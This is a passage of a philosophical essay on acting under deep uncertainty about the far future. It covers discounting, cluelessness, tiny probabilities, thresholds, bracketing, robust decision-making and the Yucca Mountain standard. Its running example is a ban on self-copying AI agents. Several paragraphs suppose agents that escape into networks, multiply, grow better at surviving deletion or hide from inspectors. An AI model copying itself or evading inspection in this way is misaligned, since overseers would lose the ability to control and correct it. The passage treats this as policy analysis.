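| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 37% |

The yearly value v might also grow. If people settle the stars at a steady speed, the number they have reached grows roughly with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the action up to 10,000 times more valuable.

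Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would, on his deliberately pessimistic assumption, raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by one in 50 trillion. If people settle the stars, the research does more good as long as events that would erase its effect happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, it does more good only if such events happen less often than about once in 83 million years.

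Nobody knows r, and the uncertainty favours acting for the far future. Suppose someone is 99% sure that r is 0.01 and gives a 1% chance to 0.00001. An action is worth 100 years at the first rate and 100,000 years at the second, so its expected value is about 1,100 years. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the rate they think is probably wrong. Averaging the rates instead would give about 0.0099 and wrongly value the action at about 101 years.

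Her discount rate should also fall the further ahead she looks. If a thousand years pass without an erasing event, she should be 99.5% sure that the lower rate was correct.

Tarsney concludes that the case for acting on the far future survives for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. In one of his calculations, someone gives star settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, gives a rate of one in a million or less another one-in-a-thousand chance. The research still comes out about 47 times better than the health programmes. He also concludes that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on such tiny probabilities, which gives people who distrust them a reason to resist it.

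The numbers apply to preventing extinction. Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values, since later generations can more easily undo them or make the same reforms themselves. A higher r would weaken the case for the copying ban.

### Selection as an eraser

Forecasts of far-future selection give another reason to expect a high r. If competition favours ruthless agents, it will gradually undo whatever people have done to make agents kinder.

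Suppose that ruthless agents already make up most of a population and leave 1% more copies per generation than kind ones. A campaign then persuades developers to release some extra kind agents. These agents and their descendants shrink as a share of the population by about 1% per generation, so the campaign's total effect is the same as if its initial effect lasted about 100 generations. If a generation takes three months, that is 25 years.

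Starting earlier helps less than one might expect. Suppose ruthless agents are still rare, and an enormous effort makes them 10,000 times rarer. With a 1% advantage per generation, they need about 930 generations to make up the difference, or about 230 years at the same speed. After that, the population is as it would have been without the effort.

People who want to act on an end-state forecast are confident in it because they think wars, inventions and treaties won't change where competition leads. By the same reasoning, a law passed this year won't change it either. Their actions can change the outcome only if it depends on what happens along the way, and in that case they can't be as confident in the forecast.

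Selection can't bring back an extinct species, so preventing extinction is one action whose effects it would not undo. But if competition leads to something terrible, survival is worth less than it seems, so a forecast of that outcome weakens the case for preventing extinction too.

An action can also change what competition rewards. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who reliably restore helpful AI systems after failures give helpfulness a competitive advantage, and selection then preserves it as long as they keep doing so. There may also be several possible end states. Chassang's farmers settle into sharing or selfishness depending on which type has the larger share at the start. In such cases, an early action could matter for an extremely long time, because selection would maintain the state it led to. To predict the effect, we would have to know that competition has this structure and which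 side of the threshold the population is on.

The last possibility is to stop selection, as a copying ban does while it holds. Suppose a ban has a 2% chance of becoming part of a political order that lasts a million years, and that governments otherwise abandon it after 1,000 years on average. Its expected duration is about 21,000 years, and 95% of that comes from the million-year order. The far-future case for the ban therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that such an order forms. An authority able to enforce one rule for a million years could enforce many others, including harmful ones, so most of the possible harm comes from the same chance.

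### Reasons on both sides

A lasting effect gives us no reason to act if we can't tell whether it is good. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a simple form of this problem, called cluelessness, from a complex one.

In Thorstad's example of simple cluelessness, a driver who takes her car today might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into the founder's chief opponent. Either crash could change history, but she has no reason to think one more likely than the other. The possibilities cancel out, so she can decide whether to drive on ordinary grounds.

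In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them against each other. The copying ban is an example. As long as people approve each copy, they can notice a bad trait and select against it, as breeders do. But enforcing the ban means watching most of the world's large computers. Whoever does that can decide whose AI systems multiply, and may never give up the power. Meanwhile, developers who respect the law will stop making unapproved copies, and the ban will select for agents that can hide from inspectors.

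These reasons concern different mechanisms, so they don't cancel out the way the driver's possibilities do. The strength of each depends on things like how well inspectors will be able to detect a hidden copy in ten or fifty years.

Some philosophers think that a person in this position should hold a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, rather than a single one. Suppose a legislator thinks the ban has a 2% to 6% chance of preventing a terrible future that would otherwise happen, and a 1% to 5% chance of causing one. If the difference in value between a good far future and a terrible one is 100 points, the expected value of the ban ranges from −3 to +5 points.

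The owner of the house on the hillside also had a wide range of probabilities, but buying the anchors was justified at every probability in that range. The legislator's range includes some probabilities at which the ban is justified and others at which it is not.

Her situation also differs from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, a small extra benefit to one makes it the better option. But if she learned that the ban would also prevent some computer crime, worth 0.1 points, the range would move to between −2.9 and +5.1, and she still couldn't say that the ban is better than doing nothing.

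In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen combines this problem with the maximality rule, which allows any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. The rule allows the legislator to either pass or reject the ban. Mogensen argues that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, and that many priorities that effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with limited resources) have proposed are therefore hard to reconcile with apparently reasonable ways of choosing under uncertainty.

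Tarsney's results don't address this argument, because he assumes precise probabilities throughout. His model shows how much a lasting improvement would be worth, but he assumes that the action makes the improvement more likely.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of posts in 2025, summarised in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), that the problem is more basic than ordinary uncertainty. Before rolling a die, we can list every outcome even though we don't know which will happen, but we can't do this for the whole future. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. It covers outcomes that nobody has thought of and the many outcomes that we can describe only coarsely. For example, "one country controls all copying" might mean an honest inspectorate or a permanent tyranny, so we can't put one value on it.

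He argues from three premises:

1. To prefer one action on the ground that it is better for everyone, we need reason to think that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to think that such a reasoner would rank either action above the other, or rank them equal.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any pair of actions is that coarse.

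He concludes that concern for everyone's good, counted across the whole future, gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other. A person can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate.

DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't assume unknown effects cancel, as they would in simple cluelessness, because discovering one consideration changes what we should expect of the others. For example, a legislator who learns that a ban selects for concealment has some reason to suspect that enforcement would backfire in other ways too. Another discovery might give her reason to suspect the opposite. She can't say whether the unknown effects favor the ban overall, but she has no reason to assume that they balance exactly.

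Schwitzgebel shows how easily a plausible story can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that a nuclear war would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would frighten any survivors into caution, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. The chance that humanity survives that period is 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it. Schwitzgebel, who does not want a nuclear war, thinks that people accept or reject such stories largely according to which ones appeal to them. Someone could similarly argue against the copying ban by saying that a small outbreak of self-copying agents might prompt governments to prevent a larger one.

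Critics object that DiGiovanni's argument would make us clueless about everything, since even someone who buys anchors for a house can't list every consequence. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our judgement if we understand the mechanism well and have often succeeded in similar cases. He thinks we lack both when we judge the total good of an action, and that our comparisons then depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

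His reply is convincing about the ban's effects a million years from now, but much less convincing about its effects over the next ten years. Governments have long inspected dangerous industries, and security researchers have removed many computer worms. The legislator can use this experience to estimate whether the ban would reduce the number of escaped agents.

### Acting on a best guess

Many people reply to cluelessness by saying that we have to choose anyway, so we should go with our best guess. The legislator can't avoid choosing, because abstaining is a choice too. If she thinks the ban is slightly more likely to be good than bad, she should vote for it.

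DiGiovanni accepts that she has to choose but denies that this gives her a reason to prefer either option. Her hunch that the ban is good is one more piece of evidence, and it doesn't determine how she should weigh the rest.

A better version of the reply is that people who commit to precise probabilities do better than chance on hard political questions a few years ahead, so a similar way of thinking should do at least a little better than chance here. DiGiovanni counts this as weak positive evidence. But our guesses about the far future may also depend on something other than the truth, such as which possibilities people find interesting. The record of long-range forecasting gives no support over the timescale that matters, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of a law's effects a million years later.

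For the copying ban, the best guess is also easy to overturn. Suppose the legislator thinks there is a 52% chance that the ban is good for the far future. She then hears an argument that she would be 1.2 times as likely to hear if the ban were bad as if it were good. Her probability falls to about 47%, and she should change her vote. In a debate this young she can expect to hear many such arguments, so her vote would depend largely on which ones she had heard before voting.

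The reply works better if she asks whether escaped agents will do serious damage in the next ten years and whether the ban would prevent it, since she can make a reasonable guess about both. If the answer to both is yes, she has a near-term reason to vote for the ban, and a forecast about the next million years adds little to it.

### Judging strategies instead of outcomes

The writer Magnus Vinding has argued that we can be radically uncertain about outcomes without being as uncertain about strategies. A beginner at chess can't predict the position thirty moves ahead, but she knows not to give away her queen for nothing, because a strong position helps in most of the ways the game might continue.

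Vinding developed a related idea for a competition described by Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, which drew 76 essays in response to DiGiovanni's argument. Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton were the judges. In Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, preferences come in degrees. The maximality rule goes from a clear verdict to none at all as soon as a single probability in the range disagrees with the others. Vinding's alternative gives more support to an option the further its range lies above that of its rival. One of his measures is

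(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B).

Two ranges that just touch score 1, and two with the same midpoint score 0. The copying ban has a range from −3 to +5, so its midpoint is 1 and its half-width is 4. It scores 0.25 against doing nothing, which we can count as exactly 0. A research programme on how to detect self-copying agents might have a range from −0.5 to +2.5. Its midpoint would also be 1, but its half-width would be 1.5, so it would score 0.67. On this measure, the legislator would have more reason to fund the research than to pass the ban.

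Vinding recommends doing more research and building up resources that people can use flexibly later. One of the judges objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague. This is a serious problem for the ban, because if the legislator lowers the bottom of her range from −3 to −6, the midpoint becomes −0.5 and the score about −0.09. The ban then goes from slightly favoured to slightly disfavoured. The problem is less serious for the research programme, whose score turns negative only if the bottom of its range falls below −2.5.

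The winning essay, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, shows that we can still reject some options under cluelessness. Suppose governments could also pass a weak ban that binds only small firms. The table gives the expected value of each option at the two ends of the legislator's range.

| Option | If the hopeful figures are right | If the gloomy figures are right |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | +5 | −3 |
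| No ban | 0 | 0 |
| Weak ban | +1 | −2 |
| Coin toss between full ban and no ban | +2.5 | −1.5 |

The weak ban is never the best option, because a coin toss between the full ban and no ban beats it at both ends of the probability range, and therefore everywhere in between. So the legislator can reject the weak ban. This limits DiGiovanni's conclusion only slightly, since she still can't rank the full ban against no ban, which is the question she most needs to answer. A judge quoted in *Results* thought that being best on some probabilities gave an option little support, since the same option may look terrible on others. The judges saw promise in the winning essays but did not change their minds significantly.

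### Keeping later choices open

If nobody can yet tell whether a permanent ban on self-copying would be good, governments might choose a policy that leaves the decision to people who will know more. For example, they could ban self-copying for five years and study it in the meantime.

Suppose a permanent ban is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100. Passing it now and never passing it both have an expected value of 0. If researchers can find out during the five years which it is, and they are right 70% of the time, a temporary ban followed by whatever they recommend has an expected value of +20.

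The calculation assumes that the people enforcing the temporary ban will let it end, but those who would abuse the power are the least likely to give it up. If they keep the temporary ban in place in 40% of the cases in which it is bad, its value falls from 20 to 6. If they do so in more than about 57% of those cases, the temporary ban is worse than no ban.

Governments could also do the research without banning anything in the meantime. This option would be worth the full 20 if agents could not escape during the five years. If there is a 25% chance that agents escape permanently, making a later ban useless, it is worth 15. The temporary ban is then better only if its enforcers refuse to lift it in fewer than about one in seven of the bad cases.

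DiGiovanni doubts that leaving decisions to the future escapes cluelessness, because we can't tell how our actions now will affect the people who decide later. The five-year ban on self-copying agents might change which country leads in AI, and that might matter more than anything the researchers find out. The objection has some force, since the +20 leaves out every effect nobody has thought of.

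But keeping choices open replaces a question about the next million years with one people can study now, namely whether it is harder to remove escaped software or to take back emergency powers. Researchers could release self-copying agents on an isolated network and measure how many survive attempts to delete them. Historians could count how often governments have given up emergency powers on the date they promised. Neither result would show how the ban would affect the far future, but each would help governments decide whether to begin with a temporary ban or research alone.

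## Low weight or exclusion

Someone who has to decide before the research is finished needs a way to handle a forecast that may well be wrong. She can give it low weight by multiplying it by a small probability, or exclude it and decide on other grounds. Intermediate methods leave out only part of a forecast or use it without giving it a probability.

Suppose a government can fund a project meant to prevent harmful competition among AI agents in the far future. The money would otherwise do one unit of good now, such as saving one life. An adviser gives the continuation, direction and value claims a probability of 0.5 each, given the claims before them, so the chance that all three are true is 0.125. She thinks the project cannot do harm and, if all three claims are true, has a 0.001 chance of turning a terrible future into a good one. Its overall chance of doing so is one in 8,000, so on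 expected value it is worth funding if the good future is more than 8,000 units better than the terrible one.

A low weight can still have a lot of influence. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, calculates that if humanity lasts another 87,000 years with a constant population of 11 billion, about 12 trillion more people will live. If the good future is one unit better for each of them, the project is worth about 1.5 billion units. If the adviser cut each 0.5 to 0.1, it would still be worth 12 million units.

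Suppose the project might also backfire and make the future worse by the same amount. If the three claims are true, the adviser can say only that the chance of this is between 0.0005 and 0.002. If the difference between the futures is 80,000 units, the project's expected effect on the far future is between −10 and +5 units. Halving the weight on the forecast narrows the range to between −5 and +2.5 units, but the adviser still can't tell whether the expected effect is good or bad.

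A small enough weight does settle whether to pay for the project, because its cost of one unit is certain. In this case, if the weight is below 0.025, even the most favourable figure gives an expected gain of less than one unit. But the forecast then no longer affects the decision, so the adviser might as well have excluded it. If the difference between the futures were 8 trillion units, the weight would have to be below one in four billion to rule out the project.

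### Allowing for a flawed argument

The weight should allow for the chance that the argument behind the forecast is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, A a sound argument and ¬A a flawed one. Then

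P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

For example, a report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and that the disaster would have one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. Her estimate should be just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

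Ord and colleagues applied this to the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the annual risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below two in a billion. The analysis took about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet however great the risk was. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected for this.

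If an argument implies a very high probability, doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. This applies to most forecasts of far-future selection, because forecasters argue that an outcome is likely if their assumptions hold. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that Hanson's assumptions are adequate, and a 0.95 probability that hasty colonists fill the frontier if they are. The overall probability then depends on how likely hasty colonists are to fill it if the assumptions fail. If that probability is 0.05, the overall probability is 0.32, and if it is 0.6, the overall probability is about 0.71. We can't get that probability from Hanson's model.

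Ord and colleagues separate errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1800s Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody knew about radioactivity. An American nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers, who understood the physics, had left the decay of one of the particles involved out of their model. In forecasts of far-future selection, the basic theory is sound and the calculations are usually simple, so most of the doubt concerns the model, which includes assumptions about who competes, what they inherit and who might stop them.

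A second argument can reduce this doubt if it doesn't depend on the first. The main safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three parts. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. The second was that if they didn't, natural collisions with cosmic rays would produce stable ones too. Those could be harmless and the collider's dangerous only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they couldn't. The third was that even stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Hanson's, Bostrom's and Hendrycks's forecasts don't support each other like this, because all three assume that nobody restrains the competitors, so a lasting world government would prevent all three outcomes.

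The formula also applies to the adviser's belief that the project cannot do harm. If there is a 1% chance that her reasons are flawed, and a 10% chance of harm if they are, the chance of harm is 0.001, as large as the chance that the project helps. Real cases that match the harmless version of the example are therefore hard to find.

### When tiny probabilities decide everything

There is a good argument for giving these forecasts low weight rather than excluding them. Someone who always maximises expected value takes account of every possibility and changes her mind gradually as evidence comes in. Defenders of the rule also argue that people who break its underlying principles can be led through a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them certain to lose.

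The main objection is that when the stakes are vast, tiny probabilities can determine what we should do. In Pascal's Mugging, a case Kosonen discusses, a stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in exchange for a little money. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying. But if Pascal thinks there is any chance that the stranger can deliver whatever he promises, the stranger can raise the offer until paying him has a positive expected value. In another version, the stranger wants two pounds for a pint of ale and claims that the brewery needs the money to finish a vaccine that will save humanity.

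Pascal could avoid paying by giving the stranger's story a probability of exactly zero. But then no evidence could change his mind, even if the stranger took him to the Seventh Dimension. He could also assume a limit on how good an outcome can be. Kosonen finds this implausible in ethics, because it implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than saving any number, however large, with a probability of almost one.

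Another reply is that tiny probabilities on opposite sides cancel out. Ord and colleagues say we needn't worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, because there is no plausible mechanism and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that it would be suspiciously convenient if such chances cancelled exactly in every case. If they don't, someone who accepts tiny probabilities of infinite value will spend her life looking for slight differences between the chances.

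This objection is more serious for the leverage claim than for the forecast of selection. A probability of 0.125 is far larger than the mugger's. The small probability in the example is the chance that the project changes the outcome, which would be much smaller for a single person than for a government. Tarsney reached a similar conclusion about longtermism.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

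In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea is about three centuries old, and its supporters have set very different thresholds, according to Kosonen.

| Who | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies in one day, which reasonable people usually ignore |
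| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that a 47-year-old and a 37-year-old man die within 24 hours |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | He treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as impossible |

The project has a 1 in 8,000 chance of changing the outcome, which is above all three thresholds. An official responsible for a thousandth of the project has a 1 in 8 million chance. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore this chance, but Monton would count it. Monton accepts that the threshold is partly a matter of personal judgement.

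Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes the best case for a threshold. It argues that our evidence usually isn't precise enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round them down to zero. For example, nobody has grounds for saying that a law passed today has a one-in-a-trillion chance, rather than one in a quadrillion, of determining which minds exist in a million years.

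But the result depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Kosonen gives the example of an asteroid that causes extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. The chance of extinction in any one hour is negligible, even if the chance this century is high. Similarly, if joyless workers have a 12.5% chance of taking over in the next million years, and every year is equally likely, the chance for any given year is one in 8 million. Someone who treated each year as a separate outcome and used Buffon's threshold would ignore the whole forecast.

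Under a simple threshold, a benefit can also count for nothing even when it requires no sacrifice, since an act with a negligible chance of saving a life counts as no better than one that certainly saves nobody. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude a possibility will refuse a bet on it at any odds, because they have given it a probability of zero.

A threshold also makes people vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose a man ignores chances below one in 10,000. He would rather have a one in 5,000 chance of saving a million people than save one person for certain. He holds a ticket that gives him this chance if a four-sided die lands on 1. His chance of saving the million is therefore one in 20,000, so he considers the ticket worthless and pays a dollar to swap it for one that saves one person if the die lands on 1. If it does, he pays another dollar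 to swap back. Either way, he would have done better to keep his first ticket. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, considers several ways to avoid this exploitation and concludes that the problem undermines the case for ignoring small probabilities.

Thresholds work badly for the project that might backfire. With Buffon's threshold, the adviser would ignore the chance of harm at the bottom of her range (one in 16,000) but count it at the top (one in 4,000). The expected effect would then range from +10 to −10, a wider range than before.

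In a more careful version, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, people order the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only those at each end, up to the threshold probability. The result no longer depends on how finely they divide the outcomes. But tail discounting excludes very little of what the forecasters fear. The adviser would ignore Bostrom's joyless world only if the total chance of a future at least that bad were below the threshold, and she puts that chance at 12.5%.

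Tail discounting might exclude the best futures, in which people settle the stars or create vast numbers of digital minds. Without those futures, the figures in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) imply that finding more asteroids would do less good per dollar than malaria nets, but that AI safety work would still do more. Kosonen therefore argues that ignoring small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

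A threshold for the chance of making a difference is harder to reconcile with the case for acting. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of 100,000 cheap rockets has one chance in 20,000 of deflecting it. Anyone who applied Buffon's threshold to each rocket would launch none, although launching all of them would succeed more than 99% of the time. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen uses a similar case to argue that people should consider what they can achieve together. A reader objected that someone who judges acts purely by their effects has no reason to count a collective probability, because she can't control what the others do.

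### Setting aside effects nobody can judge

Thresholds exclude an effect because it is improbable, whereas people who use bracketing set aside any effect they are clueless about, however probable, and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a donor who can pay for malaria nets or grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The nets save a child's life but might increase the population and exhaust the world's resources. The table shows the value of each gift to each party.

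| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor grants the wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected total is 6. If she pays for the nets, the chance is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, so the expected total is between −60 and 15. She can't rank the two gifts, because 6 lies within that range. But if she leaves out the future people, the nets are better by 10 to 1, which is what most people would expect.

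The project that may backfire is a similar case. The adviser sets aside its effects on the far future and counts only its cost of one unit, so she should advise against it. If the project clearly could not do harm, she would have no reason to set those effects aside, and they would count in full. Bracketing therefore doesn't exclude forecasts just because they are about the far future. Kollin and colleagues think that in practice it favours near-term effects, because we are usually clueless about the far future but can often judge the next few years. They argue that even if we knew which permanent states of the world would be good, we wouldn't know which of our actions lead to them. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

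Bracketing individuals can lead to a different choice than bracketing groups. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Carl, depending on an event nobody can predict. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man would get nothing under the first. The total is always 11 for the first option and 20 for the second. If we set aside each person we are clueless about, only Ann is left, and we choose the first option, which is worse. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups whose totals we can compare. Here that is all three people, so we choose the second option.

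Their bracketing method can still rank options in a circle, because each comparison may set aside different people. In theory a trader could exploit this, so they first rule out any plan that at some stage involves choosing an option that is clearly worse overall, and use bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. They suspect that this rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering information that would make someone less clueless. That would be a serious weakness for far-future selection, where more research is among the easiest proposals to defend.

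The best argument for bracketing is that it lets people act on what they know. The main objection is that being clueless about which option is better doesn't make the options equally good, as the legislator's case showed, so a small extra reason doesn't necessarily decide the matter. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes this point in a related debate. Kollin and colleagues reply that the objection assumes what it is meant to prove, because on their view an effect we are clueless about gives no reason either way.

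Another problem arises when the stakes are large. Suppose the difference between the futures is a billion units, and the adviser puts the chance that the project backfires between 0.0005 and 0.00099. The whole range is below the 0.001 chance that it helps, so the far future counts, and its expected value is at least 1,250 units. If she raises the top of her range to 0.00101, she has to set the far future aside completely. A change of 0.00002, far smaller than anyone could justify with evidence, would turn an overwhelming case for the project into a case against it.

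### Doing acceptably in many futures

Engineers and policy analysts often avoid giving probabilities to long-range forecasts. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in the RAND Corporation's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, recommend using computers to generate many scenarios, looking for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them, then searching for scenarios in which it fails and adjusting it. They favour strategies that governments can change as they learn more. Harmful selection would be one of the scenarios, and it wouldn't matter much whether its probability was 3% or 30%.

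The table gives made-up scores out of 100 for three responses to the risk of harmful competition among AI agents.

| Option | Competition is harmless | Competition is harmful | Competition is harmless, but treaty enforcers abuse their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Global treaty | 75 | 100 | 40 |
| Monitoring, with a treaty later if needed | 75 | 55 | 70 |

If 50 is an acceptable score, only monitoring is acceptable in every scenario. The treaty has a higher average but scores below 50 in the last scenario. This method is attractive because no single scenario can decide everything, however high its stakes, so the adviser can include the harmful scenario without letting it outweigh the others.

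The result depends on the measure, though. Analysts often use regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option in the same scenario. The treaty comes out ahead on this measure because its largest regret is 40, compared with 45 for monitoring and 80 for doing nothing. The result also depends on the choice of scenarios. If we added one in which AI agents escape before anyone can negotiate a treaty, monitoring might score 30, and no option would be acceptable in every scenario.

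In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this approach is plausible only because people tacitly use probabilities, which the method is supposed to do without. For example, an analyst who leaves out a scenario in which ghosts enforce the treaty presumably does so because it is too unlikely. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the best one, taking uncertainty into account.

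Far-future selection is also difficult to score because the scores assume that we know what each option would do in each scenario. That assumption is often reasonable for the next few decades, but over a million years it is the same as the leverage claim. The table below applies the methods to the original project, with a difference of 80,000 units between the futures.

| Method | The project cannot do harm | The project may backfire |
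|---|---|---|
| Low weight | Pay for it: +10 for a cost of 1 | No verdict: −10 to +5 |
| Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Pay for it | No verdict: −10 to +10 |
| Bracketing | Pay for it | Don't pay for it |
| Acceptable in every scenario | Pay for it | No verdict: either choice could lose 80,000 |

The project is worth doing under all four methods if it cannot do harm. If it may backfire, only bracketing leads to a decision, and it does so by leaving out the far future.

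### A standard for the next million years

In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a safety standard, based on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, for nuclear waste that the government planned to bury under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Some of the waste would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and the rule had to cover the next million years.

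In 1995 the Academy's committee reported in *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* that scientists could assess how the site's geology would behave over about a million years. It found no scientific basis for predicting how people would live there, and advised the government to settle that question as a matter of policy. In 2001 the EPA issued its first standard, which limited the radiation dose for only 10,000 years. A federal appeals court struck down that cutoff in 2004 because it departed from the Academy's findings.

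The 2008 version covers a million years. For the first 10,000 years, the most exposed person may receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the site. After that, the limit rises to 100 millirem, partly because the projections become less certain. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

The rule required the Department of Energy, which planned the repository, to consider how geology, groundwater and climate might change, but barred it from projecting changes in society, human biology, knowledge or technology. The department had to assume that these would stay as they were when it applied for a licence. The most exposed person in the calculation lives where the groundwater is most contaminated outside the controlled area, eats like the current residents of nearby Amargosa Valley and drinks two litres of the local water a day.

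Nobody expects people to live like this in the year 500,000. The fixed assumptions let geologists answer the narrower question of whether the site would expose someone like us to too much radiation. They also stop the department from arguing that the risk doesn't matter because doctors will have cured cancer by then, and opponents from assuming that future residents will drink ten times as much water.

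The rule treats accidental drilling in a similar way. The department has to assume that someone looking for water drills a single hole through a waste container, at the earliest time when the drillers might not notice it, and then calculate the resulting dose. It doesn't have to estimate how likely future people are to drill into the waste.

The rule also allows the department to leave out natural events with less than one chance in 100 million per year. Over 10,000 years, that adds up to one chance in 10,000, the same as Buffon's threshold. Over a million years it adds up to about 1%, so the department can ignore some events much more likely than any Buffon would have ignored.

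The Yucca Mountain rule suggests that a government can use the parts of a million-year forecast that rest on well-understood mechanisms, hold constant the parts nobody can predict, and state openly that the constant parts are assumptions. For far-future selection, the well-understood parts include the arithmetic of how fast copies multiply and perhaps the physics of space travel. The parts to hold constant would include future laws and what people want from AI systems.

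For example, regulators could ask what would happen if an AI agent escaped into computer networks with today's security. Suppose each copy makes three more before its owner deletes it, and a quarter of those survive. Each copy then leaves 0.75 surviving copies on average. After 20 generations, 1,000 escaped copies would have about three surviving descendants on average, so the agents would almost certainly die out.

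But regulators would have to account for changes in the agents, just as the department had to account for changes in the climate. If selection made each generation 2% better at surviving than the last, the average number of copies each one leaves would pass 1 after 15 generations. By then about 107 copies would remain for every 1,000 that escaped, and their numbers would start to grow. Whether an agent is safe to release could therefore depend on how fast its copies improve, which researchers can measure.

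The comparison doesn't hold for forecasts about the distant future. At Yucca Mountain, people's way of life affects the dose but not how the waste decays or how water moves through the rock. Under selection, we want to predict the competitors' behaviour, which also makes up most of the environment they compete in. If regulators fixed that behaviour by assumption, there would be little left to forecast, and Bostrom's question of whether future workers will enjoy anything would be one of the first questions we lost.
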